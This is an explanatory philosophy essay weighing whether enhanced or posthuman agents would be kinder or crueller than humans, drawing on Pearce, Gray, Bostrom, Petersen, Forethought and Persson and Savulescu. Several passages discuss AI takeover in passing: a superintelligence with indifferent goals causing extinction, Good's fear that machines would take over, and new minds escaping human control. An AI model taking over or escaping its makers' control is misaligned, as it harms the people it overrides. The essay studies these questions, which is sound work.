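# Would enhanced or posthuman agents be more benevolent than humans, or as brutal with more power?

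## What the question asks

Philosophers and futurists have long disagreed about how beings far more capable than any present human would treat those weaker than them. Some expect such beings to be kinder than people are. Others expect human rivalry and cruelty to continue, with more power. Still others think competition will determine how these beings behave, whatever anyone intends. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce (2012) wrote that minds with a complete understanding of what others feel "couldn't wantonly hurt you, whether by neglect or design". In a *New Statesman* review of a book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari on the future of the species, John Gray (2017) foresaw a post-human world under a "warring pantheon of gods".

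Transhumanists such as Pearce want to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. Gray is a political philosopher who doubts that "humanity" is an agent that can want anything. The two are partly addressing different questions. Pearce describes what a certain kind of mind would be like, while Gray describes who would build new kinds of mind and who would get hold of them (governments and corporations, then criminal cartels, terrorist networks and cults). Both could be right if the builders never made the kind of mind Pearce describes.

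### Posthumans and the routes to them

A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans have made, and whose basic capacities far exceed those of any present human. Enhancement is a deliberate change that raises a capacity such as intelligence, lifespan or self-control above its normal human range. Most enhancements would not produce a posthuman. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, counts vaccination as an enhancement.

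In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a stricter version of the first definition. He names three general capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition and emotion. A being is posthuman if at least one of them greatly exceeds the most that any current human could reach without new technology. A person who stayed healthy to the age of 300 with ordinary cognition and emotions would therefore qualify, whether or not they were kind. The question is only worth asking if the definition leaves out kindness, and Bostrom's mostly does. The partial exception is emotion, which for Bostrom includes responding to other people with appropriate feeling, so a being that excelled at that might be kind almost by definition.

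Bostrom imagines a kind posthuman who, at 170, is always ready to feel with those who suffer misfortunes and works with a voluntary organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals. But he assumes these traits rather than deriving them from the longer life or the sharper mind. His paper doesn't need to derive them, because it defends the claim that such a life could be very good for the person living it. He explicitly sets aside the social consequences of creating posthumans, and he grants that some posthuman ways of being would be horrible.

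Writers use "posthuman" in different senses. Sorgner reports that the futurist FM-2030 took posthumans to be a new species, whereas Bostrom leaves them within the human one. That difference matters little here, but it does matter whether humans would still exist alongside posthumans. The Transhumanist FAQ, *What is Transhumanism?*, whose contributors include Max More, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, says that the arrival of posthumans does not imply that there are no humans any more. If both are alive together, ordinary humans would most likely be the weaker party.

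The FAQ lists three kinds of posthuman that could exist. The first is a biological human profoundly altered by the combined effect of many smaller changes. This would probably require either redesigning the body with advanced nanotechnology or combining other methods, such as genetic engineering, drugs and brain-machine interfaces. The second is an enhanced upload. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) describes uploading as reproducing on a computer the detailed processes of a particular human brain. An upload could keep back-up copies of itself and travel as information at the speed of light. The third is a wholly artificial mind, not copied from a human.

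Authors who use the same word often have different routes in mind. Pearce means biological descendants, both children whose parents chose their genes and adults who edit their own genomes, take designer drugs and carry chips in their brains. He believes that digital computers have no experiences, and he sees no good reason to assume that a brain copied onto one would have them. His sentence about minds that could not wantonly hurt anyone therefore gives no assurance about artificial ones. Gray works from Harari's list, which runs from rewritten genes through the merging of bodies with devices to software that replaces the organic brain. Unlike Harari, he sees no reason why machines should not become self-aware, and he suspects that they might then be as inwardly divided as people. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which Guive Assadi wrote at the Center for the Governance of AI, is partly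 about "digital minds", a term broad enough to include uploads as well as artificial minds. Assadi focuses on their ability to copy themselves easily and change quickly to suit their work.

The relevant evidence depends on how such an agent is created. A genetically altered person would still have a brain with roughly the usual mammalian structure, and an upload would at least begin with the motives of the person copied, so findings about human psychology plausibly apply to both for a while. They apply much less reliably to an artificial mind, whose motives depend on how its makers built it.

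Moral enhancement is a deliberate change meant to make an agent's motives or conduct morally better, and it needs to be kept separate from other kinds of enhancement. Pearce considers several moral enhancements, including a safe, lifelong equivalent of MDMA, a drug that makes its users feel intense affection, though he thinks mass medication is politically implausible. If a person took such a drug and became gentler, that would show that chemistry can alter kindness, but it would leave open whether greater intelligence or a longer life would by itself make an agent kinder.

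### Kindness to equals and kindness to the helpless

Benevolence means caring about the good of others for their own sake, whether or not they can repay or retaliate. Reciprocal cooperation means helping or sparing others because they can return the favour or the harm. Mere restraint means leaving others alone without caring what happens to them, perhaps out of habit or because there is nothing to gain from harming them.

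Suppose one farmer controls the sluice on a river and her downstream neighbour controls the only road to market. She lets water through and he lets her carts pass, so an observer can't tell what sort of person she is. Then someone builds a second road, and the neighbour can no longer offer her anything or threaten her. If she kept the sluice open only to use his road, she will close it once she finds a use for the water. If she is merely restrained, she will leave it as it was, even in a drought when his crop is dying and she has water to spare. If she is benevolent, she will open it wider.

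Her conduct in the drought tests her concern for the powerless, meaning benevolence towards those who can neither reward nor punish. Every account of how posthumans would behave has to address this test, which is the hardest one available because no prudential reason for treating the other party well remains. The test also limits what much otherwise encouraging evidence can prove. When two parties of similar strength deal fairly with each other, an observer learns that they are capable of reciprocal cooperation, but not how either would behave after the second road is built.

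A further complication is who counts as someone to be concerned for. Allen Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, discusses the philosopher Joseph Vukov's criterion of personhood, under which a being is a person if it belongs to a natural kind whose members normally have some advanced cognitive capacity. A human with severe brain damage qualifies, because humans normally have such capacities. So would a posthuman, even one of another species. But Vukov doesn't specify which capacities count as advanced, and Porter sees this as a problem. Bostrom has compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human with the gap between a human and a beetle. If the gap between posthumans and humans were that large, Porter sees no reason in principle why posthumans would set the threshold low enough for any human to qualify.

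Such posthumans could scrupulously respect the rights of persons and still treat humans the way humans treat beetles. Porter's worry is serious for any ethics that begins by asking who is a person, but less serious for benevolence as defined above, since an agent that cares about suffering need not decide whether the sufferer is a person before it helps.

### Four outcomes

The distinctions so far concern motives. The worlds that might result need separate names, partly because good motives can produce bad worlds and vice versa.

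In a benevolent outcome, the strong use their abilities for the good of the weak, but humans do not necessarily carry on as they are. Pearce acknowledges that the benevolence he predicts would not be "distinctively human-friendliness", because the superintelligences he describes might rework a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". Someone who would prefer to remain a person might reasonably doubt that this was a kindness. The answer depends on whether a being's good consists only in how it feels or also includes what it wants for itself, and people who favour benevolent posthumans can disagree about that.

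An outcome is cruel if the strong harm the weak because they want them harmed or enjoy the spectacle. It is indifferent if the strong do not care about the weak, who survive or perish as a side effect of something else. Gray says his new gods might stir up destruction in the human world to relieve the tedium of immortality, or might be too absorbed in their own rivalries to notice humans, and that nobody can tell which. *What is Transhumanism?* says that either indifferent or hostile goals could lead a superintelligence to cause human extinction. The distinction makes little difference to the dead, but it matters considerably for predicting or preventing the harm, because an indifferent agent building a road will spare a village if going round it is just as easy, while a cruel one will go out of its way to burn the village down.

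The remaining outcome is a world with no one left who can be benefited. Assadi takes an extreme hypothetical case from Bostrom, in which digital minds compete for work and gradually lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete. Many philosophers hold that only a conscious being can fare well or badly. If they are right, such a world might be full of activity but contain nobody who could be treated kindly or cruelly. In an indifferent outcome, neglected beings still exist, and someone might later improve their lives. This world would contain no suffering, and quite possibly no cruelty would have led to it, so someone looking only for brutality would find nothing wrong.

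### Three questions and four positions

"Would posthumans be more benevolent than humans?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- What does greater ability do to an agent's motives?
- What does power over others do to its conduct?
- Which agents does competition leave in charge?

A woman whose intelligence rose far above the human range, and who came to care more about strangers as a result, might still treat people under her command worse than she would have treated equals if they could not refuse her. She might also lose to rivals who devoted no resources to strangers, and her motives would then have little effect. Even thoroughly selfish agents could behave decently for centuries if each had neighbours strong enough to retaliate against mistreatment.

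Ability and power are especially easy to confuse because they often rise together. A society with better science usually has better weapons too, so we can't tell just from how it treats its neighbours whether its behaviour is due to ability or power. But an individual can have one without the other, like a brilliant slave or a dull heir to a throne.

The four main positions depend on different questions. Pearce holds that cruelty and neglect are failures of understanding, so a mind that understood others completely would care about them. Gray holds that posthumans would emerge from conflicts between human groups and continue those conflicts with greater power. Assadi, drawing on earlier work by Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, argues that competition may push the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, whatever the agents intend. Defenders of altruism reply that agents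 with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals and so need not lose to them, a premise called the strategy-stealing assumption.

Only the last two conflict directly, since both are about who wins. Pearce could be right about motives and Assadi right about survivors, in which case minds with full understanding would be kind but would soon become rare. Pearce himself sees a version of this problem in one of the moral enhancements he considers, permanently raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust and bonding. He notes that people who had the treatment could be exploited by everyone who had declined it.

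## The case that deeper understanding brings benevolence

Pearce argues that IQ tests leave out part of intelligence. They measure pattern-matching, rule-following and mathematical skill, but not the ability to grasp what another creature's experience is like from the inside. Some sociopaths score well on these tests, know that their victims suffer, and don't care. Most people would take this as evidence that intelligence and kindness have little to do with each other, but Pearce thinks these sociopaths don't fully understand what their victims experience. On his view, a mind without such gaps in its knowledge would be kind.

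His argument in *The Biointelligence Explosion* has five steps:

1. An intelligent agent represents the world adequately, and a more intelligent agent represents more of it more accurately.
2. Other minds' feelings are part of the world. That someone is in agony is as objective a fact as the mass of an electron.
3. To represent a pain fully is to feel it as one's own.
4. An agent that feels another's pain as its own can't wantonly inflict it, just as a person whose hand is in a fire doesn't stop to ask whether to pull it out.
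5. So a mind that fully understood everyone could not wantonly hurt anyone.

Pearce's model for full representation is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people who see someone else hurt feel the hurt themselves. His lecture slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* quote a synaesthete called Alice, who has never understood how anyone can enjoy bloodthirsty films, since she can't look at such things and feels them too. His posthumans would have a much wider version of her condition, covering every kind of feeling in every kind of creature. They would combine it with the systematic reasoning that IQ tests measure, and Pearce calls the result "full-spectrum superintelligence".

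Pearce argues that selfishness is a factual error. Each of us experiences the world as though it centred on us, so our own toothache seems to matter more than a stranger's torture. He calls this the egocentric delusion. On his account, natural selection has favoured it for hundreds of millions of years because it helped animals pass on their genes, but it is still false, and a mind that saw the world accurately would be free of it. Ordinary people have a milder form of the sociopath's deficit, and posthumans might reasonably class all of us as "quasi-sociopaths".

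If the argument works, it supports benevolence even toward sufferers who can neither repay nor retaliate, which is its hardest test. But that benevolence would not be for humans in particular, and Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on existing in their present form. His slides suggest that posthumans might take care around us as Jain monks do around insects, sweeping the ground in front of them so as not to crush any. They also compare posthumans to adults, who do not kill babies but do aim to replace them with adults by educating them. Posthumans might "uplift" humans in the same spirit, which would be worse than the monks' kind of care for a person who wanted to stay human.

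### Understanding a pain without minding it

Hardly anyone denies that other people's feelings are real, but the first step also relies on a demanding sense of "adequately". A general who wants to predict when a besieged town will surrender has to know that the inhabitants are starving and how starving people behave, but he doesn't have to feel hungry. His understanding is adequate for his purpose, and a more intelligent general would have a better understanding of the same kind. Pearce means an understanding that is adequate to the feelings themselves, whatever the agent wants to use it for. An agent could become very powerful without ever meeting that standard.

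A skilled torturer is a harder case than the general, because he seems to understand pain itself. He knows which threat will work on which prisoner and when a pause will be worse than a blow. Pearce accepts that a partial and selective understanding of other people, which divides them into allies and rivals, makes for better torturers and interrogators. He replies that their understanding is still only partial. This saves his conclusion but limits it to agents who understand others completely. Enhancement would probably come by degrees, so the first posthumans might understand others better than we do, but still incompletely. The argument gives no reason to expect them to be kind, and some reason to expect them to be unusually good at exploiting others.

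Memory raises a further difficulty. A woman who once had a kidney stone knows what the pain is like and can recognise it in a stranger while feeling perfectly well herself. She may be sympathetic, or she may think that she got through it and so can he. If she fully understands his pain, then full understanding doesn't require feeling it, and the third step is false. If full understanding does require having the pain now, at full strength, then a mind that fully understood a million sufferers would feel all their pain at once, and it is hard to see how it could think about anything else.

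Pearce has since come close to accepting this. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* (2026), he writes that a deep understanding of suffering would drive anyone insane. He tentatively predicts that superintelligences will choose "invincible super-ignorance" and forget the suffering of earlier life as people forget a bad dream. He says he has no wish to understand cluster headaches empathically, only an urgent wish to prevent them.

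That seems sensible about headaches, but it damages Pearce's 2012 argument. If he can care about a pain he refuses to feel, caring doesn't require full understanding, and something else must be moving him. And if posthumans choose ignorance, they give up the understanding that was supposed to stop them from harming or neglecting others. Pearce could answer that they will forget suffering only after they have abolished it, since he hopes to make it "impossible and then inconceivable". But they might not have reached everyone. People who had refused alteration, or animals on a planet nobody had visited, would then depend on posthumans who no longer knew what suffering was.

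Sharing someone's pain may not lead a person to help. A mirror-touch synaesthete who finds a man trapped under a car has a strong motive to stop her own pain, and she can do that by lifting the car, if she is able to, or by walking away. Alice, for example, deals with violent films by not looking. If the synaesthete helps only to relieve herself, that isn't benevolence. Pearce's idealised mind couldn't escape the pain by walking away, because it would grasp every point of view at once. But that assumes it can't switch the faculty off, and he later predicts that it would switch it off.

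A mind that felt everyone's pain, never looked away and always cared might still harm some people to spare or please others, so the argument excludes only wanton harm. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning roughly that he puts relieving suffering before creating happiness, whereas a classical utilitarian weighs the two against each other. In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he imagines a genie offering him enormous and growing pleasure in return for someone else's growing suffering. He thinks a classical utilitarian has to accept the offer, but he would refuse it. In a discussion of whether it would be right to destroy the world to end suffering, he also says that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, although in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life.

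A classical utilitarian could agree with him completely about what agony is like and still be appalled by that switch. So knowing every first-person fact doesn't settle what to do. Pearce wrote in 2012 that idealists, by which he meant compassionate people with access to advanced weapons, were more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity.

### Minds that work differently

Gordon Worley raised another objection in a 2019 comment on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an online excerpt from Pearce's essay. He thinks Pearce assumes that a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, with the same system it uses to model itself. If I use the same system to register your burns and my own, I feel some of your pain when I recognise that you are burned. A mind that used a separate system to predict other people could recognise their burns perfectly and feel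 nothing, and Worley sees no reason to expect empathy from it.

A commenter called algekalipso replied that causal power and full-spectrum intelligence are different things. He granted that an unconscious machine could take over the world, but said it would not count as full-spectrum unless it understood every subjective point of view at least as well as we do. This is a fair defence of the definition, but he concedes most of Worley's point, since people who worry about posthumans are worried about what powerful agents will do, whether or not those agents count as full-spectrum.

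Worley's objection has less force against altered humans, who would start with human brains. But the brain chips that Pearce expects them to carry would give them the abilities of digital computers, so they could use the chips to make predictions when doing so through empathy was too painful.

The exchange also shows how much the argument depends on the definition of "full-spectrum". One of Pearce's six provisional criteria is the ability to tell the important from the trivial, because "intelligence entails understanding what does—and doesn't—matter". He later suggests a possible further criterion, that such a mind would spread immensely valuable experiences across the cosmos. If that criterion is included, the conclusion is true by definition, and a brilliant but callous posthuman would not refute it.

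In his slides, he considers the suspicion that "empathetic intelligence" is just a grander name for the personality trait of agreeableness. He answers that reading minds is hard intellectual work, which sometimes means keeping track of five or six levels of what she hopes that he believes that they want. This is a good reason to count empathy as a form of intelligence, but it doesn't connect the skill with kindness, since con artists do the same work.

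Pearce's better defence starts from his doubt that the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense. He infers that anyone who thinks *your* agony doesn't matter has failed to represent it properly. This doesn't follow as it stands, because my agony must matter to me while I feel it but may still not matter to you. For the inference to work, Pearce has to hold that agony matters regardless of whose it is, and that any competent mind would recognise this truth. He is then no longer relying on shared feeling.

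### The argument from moral knowledge

A second argument starts from moral truth and leaves out shared pain:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes.
2. Better reasoners discover more of these truths.
3. Sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive to do it.
4. So better reasoners will have more motives to do what is right.

Philosophers call the first premise moral realism and the third motivational internalism. The argument depends on both. Suppose a posthuman governor is deciding whether to make a reservoir by flooding a valley where a few thousand unenhanced people live. If realism is false, she may reason flawlessly from her own aims and decide to flood it, and there is no moral fact that she has missed. If internalism is false, she may understand exactly why flooding the valley is wrong and still do it. Even if both are true, judging the flood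 wrong gives her only some motive to refrain, and she may want the reservoir more. The argument also assumes that the flood really is wrong, though most realists would be confident of that.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought his preference was still irrational. If he was right, people can be irrational in what they ultimately want as well as in how they pursue it. A realist can then say that indifference to pain because it is someone else's resembles indifference to pain because it falls on a Tuesday. Many people will resist the comparison,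 because the difference between two people seems much less arbitrary than the difference between two days of the week.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

Bostrom (2012) makes the main objection to both arguments in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind with superhuman intelligence in this sense could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

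The thesis has an ancestor in David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every moral truth there is and carry on counting sand. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, and he describes three ways in which the thesis could survive if Hume was wrong:

- An agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override whatever motive its moral beliefs supplied.
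- Great intelligence might not bring with it the particular beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a system so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires at all.

Bostrom treats Parfit's example in the same way. The man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays could be a superb planner, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, even if he is irrational in some fuller sense. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, provided that a superintelligence could lack the faculty needed to understand them.

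A later paper, *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, makes clear how narrow the claim is. It compares the thesis to Hume's view of reason and morality but with "normatively thinner" terms, and it suggests "efficiency" as a better word than "intelligence". On this reading, Bostrom and Pearce barely contradict each other, because they use "intelligence" for two different abilities. Pearce agrees that an unconscious machine could fill the universe with bliss or with misery and have no insight into either. Bostrom chose his meaning because he wanted to know what powerful systems would do, and it suits that purpose better.

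The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of ability and goal are possible, not which are likely, though people often take it to mean more. For example, a chess grandmaster whose only ambition is to collect bus tickets is possible, but we have no reason to expect many of them. Bostrom notes that a combination may be logically possible and still very hard to produce on purpose. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophy blog's commentary on his later book, points out that his replies to critics depend heavily on the claim that a superintelligence *could* have final goals that are stable and overwhelming.

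The thesis also covers artificial agents and the whole space of possible minds, in which humans occupy one small cluster. Bostrom remarks that even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours there. Some posthumans would start inside the cluster. An upload might keep some of its human motives through later enhancement, though he warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them. If the thesis is right, intelligence does not guarantee benevolence in posthumans who begin as people, but the thesis gives no reason to expect them to lose the benevolence they had.

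A realist can accept all this and still argue that minds good at science, law and philosophy would probably follow moral reasons too, because they have a general capacity to follow reasons and it would be odd if morality were an exception. This seems fairly likely for enhanced humans, who already think in moral terms. It is less likely for artificial minds because, according to Bostrom, a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build into them than human-like values.

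### Can an agent reason its way to ethics?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, disputes that last point. He tries to show that ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows, using principles Bostrom already accepts and without assuming moral realism.

Petersen begins by observing that even a silly goal is complicated. Suppose a company tells its machine to make as many paperclips as possible. Do staples count? Do paperclips count if they are too flimsy to hold anything, or if no paper or people are left because the machine has turned them all into paperclips? No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is. Petersen argues that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it.

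Hume's view poses a dilemma for a machine that revises its final goal. If it revises the goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. To avoid this dilemma, Petersen proposes that the agent seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs and half-specified goals until they fit together and treating none of them as untouchable. Coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people already revise their goals this way. Scrooge, for example, seems to change what he fundamentally values, and for the better, when he comes to prefer company to money.

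Petersen then returns to the man who ignores Tuesdays, using a version by the philosopher Sharon Street. Street's character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, but her future self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen points out that Bostrom expects intelligent agents to protect their final goals from change, because an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its present ones. Hortense's goals in effect change twice a week. At least one strange final goal therefore also involves bad planning, which makes having odd goals harder to separate from reasoning badly than the orthogonality thesis requires.

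That supports Petersen's case, but it falls well short of showing that a superintelligence would be kind. He acknowledges an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagines a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering. Petersen replies that any superintelligence would also hold certain "arcane but crucial" beliefs, which together with coherence would be enough to make it behave ethically.

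Such a belief would have to lead an agent from consistency with its own future selves to concern for others. Algekalipso's reply to Worley contains one candidate: a mind that saw clearly would stop believing that each person is a separate subject who persists through time. If there is no deep boundary between me tomorrow and you today, ignoring your pain looks like Hortense's mistake. This may be the most promising way to join Pearce's argument to Petersen's. But it only makes an agent treat your pain as it treats its own. Gibbard's Caligula could accept the theory and still want as much suffering as possible, including what he used to call his own. He would be very unusual, though, and the theory would have more influence on anyone who already dislikes pain.

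### Would reflective agents agree?

Both arguments predict that agents who think long and well enough will end up caring about similar things. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to pursue it. Some readers of early drafts were so sure they would that they thought even a world dictator had a good chance of creating a mostly great future. Forethought concludes that such convergence "looks unlikely".

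In its main argument, the group says that if moral realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. Internalism, the premise that was supposed to turn moral knowledge into good conduct, also gives people a reason to avoid that knowledge if they suspect it would move them to act against their interests. Some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity for much the same reason. If internalism is false, people can learn the moral truth and ignore it. Pearce's superintelligences, who choose not to know what suffering is like, would also be avoiding knowledge, in their case for peace of mind.

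If realism is false, nothing outside people's own preferences would lead them to the same view. Forethought notes that two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sorts of brain produce them most efficiently. People who started from different views and reflected in different ways would probably reach different answers.

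Forethought argues that present-day agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. People now agree mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. They have also done little moral thinking so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two people who start walking from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Enhancement would give people more room to diverge, since some would stay human, others would alter their biology, and others would upload themselves and take on many different forms.

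Better advice doesn't solve the problem either, because people may not follow it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer see why their partner's interests should come first. Most people would buy the present anyway. Even people who have everything may give away little of the rest. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, could expect returns of about $800 billion a year, and give away around $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of those returns.

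Forethought takes seriously one route to convergence that is close to Pearce's. Goodness may be a property of experiences themselves, so that anyone who has a good experience tends to come to believe that it is good. Humans, aliens and artificial minds might then all be drawn to the same values. The group sees some merit in this view but doesn't think anyone should be confident of it. It thinks shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details, so it is more sceptical of the common belief that humans would converge with one another while other minds would not. On that reasoning, it would be only slightly reassuring that posthumans were our descendants.

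However, Forethought sets a high standard, a future that achieves most of the value it could have, and assumes that very few futures meet it. Posthumans could disagree forever about which kind of bliss is best and still all refuse to torture anyone or leave a weaker neighbour in pain. That would already make them kinder than we are, and the case against convergence on the best possible future is much weaker against this limited agreement.

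Forethought estimates the expected value of the future, assuming that humanity survives, as a share of what that value could be. It does not estimate the probability of convergence. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, had earlier put the share at less than 1%. He raised his estimate to close to 10% because of some of the essay's arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. Forethought places more hope in a minority who come to care about what is good overall, and who then bargain with everyone else, than in convergence.

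## The case that more power enlarges human failings

Gray expects governments and companies that already compete with one another to create posthumans and use them in that competition, whatever a mind with perfect understanding would want.

In *The human era is ending*, Gray (2023) describes how I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime code-breaker, changed his mind about ultra-intelligent machines. In 1965 Good wrote that human survival depended on building one early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, even if they didn't hate people, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

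Gray argues that nobody can act for the species. Humanity is many people with conflicting values and purposes, so whoever can get hold of a new power uses it for their own ends. When Harari wrote that "we" need to manipulate human biochemistry to make the world happier, Gray asked who "we" were. The magazine *The New Atlantis*, discussing Gray's review, noted a resemblance to C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, in which a class of Conditioners remakes everyone else. It added that futurists always imagine themselves among the Conditioners. Lewis didn't explore what would happen if the Conditioners disagreed with one another, as Gray thinks they would.

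Gray argues that the makers would modify their creations to suit themselves, the new species would then modify themselves, and some would escape human control. One type might become dominant for a while, but he sees nothing to suggest that it would remain so. Gray also wrote in 2023 that there was "no chance of any pause" in work on artificial intelligence. A company or government may well stop for a time, but his argument requires only that some rival continue.

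Gray also calls posthuman evolution drift, with no direction or endpoint. If he is right, neither he nor Pearce can know whether it would preserve human rivalry or end it. In his review of Harari's book, Gray wrote that warring gods would rule a posthuman world, but by 2023 he was saying only that the outcome "could be" more like that.

Makers also don't always pass on their own motives. A greedy company might build a gentle nurse because patients will pay for one. But the people whose treatment is in doubt are those who can't pay, and the company has no such reason to make the nurse gentle with them.

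Many transhumanists share Gray's low opinion of people. In Daily Philosophy's *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, Ian James Kidd argues that much of transhumanism rests on misanthropy, which he defines as a negative verdict on the moral condition of humankind that needn't involve hating anyone. On this view, people are greedy and cowardly partly because they have bodies, appetites and fears, and teaching and political reform won't cure them of these vices. Posthumans might lack both the vices and the needs behind them.

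It is reasonable to hope that enhancement would reduce some vices, since someone who can't starve has less reason to hoard grain. But freedom from hunger and death wouldn't settle a fight between two brothers over a throne. Kidd also notes that some misanthropes blame greed on social and economic systems more than on individuals. If they are right, a posthuman society could still be greedy even if each of its members were less greedy than we are.

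### Old dispositions and new weapons

Human failings grow with human power only if knowledge accumulates while character stays roughly the same. A chemistry student can start from what chemists took three centuries to find out, but she has to acquire patience and honesty for herself.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu developed this contrast into an argument in a 2008 paper and then in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) summarises the argument. For nearly all of history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu hypothesise that human moral psychology is adapted to those conditions. In a public debate with the philosopher John Harris, published as *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and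 Savulescu, 2015), Savulescu said that people care mostly about their family, their friends and a community of about 150, that they can feel for a single sufferer but not for a large number, and that they rarely think about the distant future.

Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has become rarer. They quote an estimate by the psychologist Steven Pinker that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had been as deadly in proportion to population as wars in a typical tribal society. The decline counts against the view that people never improve, though better institutions may explain it without any change in character. Persson and Savulescu suspect that tolerance often hides a fear of outsiders that returns when resources run short, citing the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They add that weapons are now so much more powerful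 that a single outbreak of violence could wipe out all life on Earth.

They also argue that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. Few will ever be able to save that many, because a group of people would have to be in danger and the driver in a position to rescue them.

Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". One of his counterexamples was the smallpox vaccine, since permanent protection may eventually save more people than the disease killed. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year World Health Organization programme covering every country, and that the vaccine required sophisticated medical research. English settlers, by contrast, spread the disease among Aboriginal Australians and American Indians by handing out infected blankets.

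Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. Their most extreme case is "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Harris objected that if a madman can destroy the world by setting off a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu answer that this saves the world only from that madman, and that another may appear tomorrow.

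Their answer seems right, and it explains why the asymmetry matters. An attacker has to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every attack. But it doesn't follow that defenders must eventually fail. Persson and Savulescu point out that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage or prevent them from doing so. We therefore can't reliably predict how many people will be killed from how easy it is to kill them.

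In the mid-twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain comparable power this century through biological weapons and other new technologies. Among that many people, a few are bound to want to use it. If drugs or genetic changes made scientists cleverer, those few would have better weapons sooner.

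Persson and Savulescu's argument requires only that a few posthumans be bad. If any one of them could end all life, everyone would still be at risk even if the average posthuman were kinder than the average human. The argument doesn't depend on posthumans being worse than humans, or on power corrupting, which is a question for studies of powerholders.

### A worked example

This example is hypothetical and doesn't estimate any real risk. Suppose that N agents could each cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the risk depends on p multiplied by N.

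| Capable agents | Each agent's yearly chance | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 0.01% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | about 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 20 million | about 39% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 1% |

The risk rises from negligible in the first row to more likely than not in the second because more people have the power, not because anyone is more wicked. If moral enhancement makes everyone half as dangerous, as in the third row, the average wait for a catastrophe goes from about one year to about two. With ten million capable agents, each would have to become 10,000 times less dangerous to bring the risk back down to 0.01%.

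The last row describes a treatment that makes everyone who receives it harmless but reaches only 99% of the ten million. The remaining 100,000 would still produce a yearly risk of about 1%, or roughly an even chance of catastrophe over seventy years.

Even that assumes the people who go without treatment are no worse than the rest. At the debate between Harris and Savulescu, an audience member pointed out that most volunteers would be people already reluctant to act immorally. Savulescu replied that moral enhancement would never be universal and could only change probabilities, and he pointed to political leaders, whose decisions matter a great deal. This is a good reason to want better leaders, but it doesn't help much with a lone attacker. If nearly all the danger came from 100,000 of the ten million and none of them volunteered, treating everyone else would make hardly any difference.

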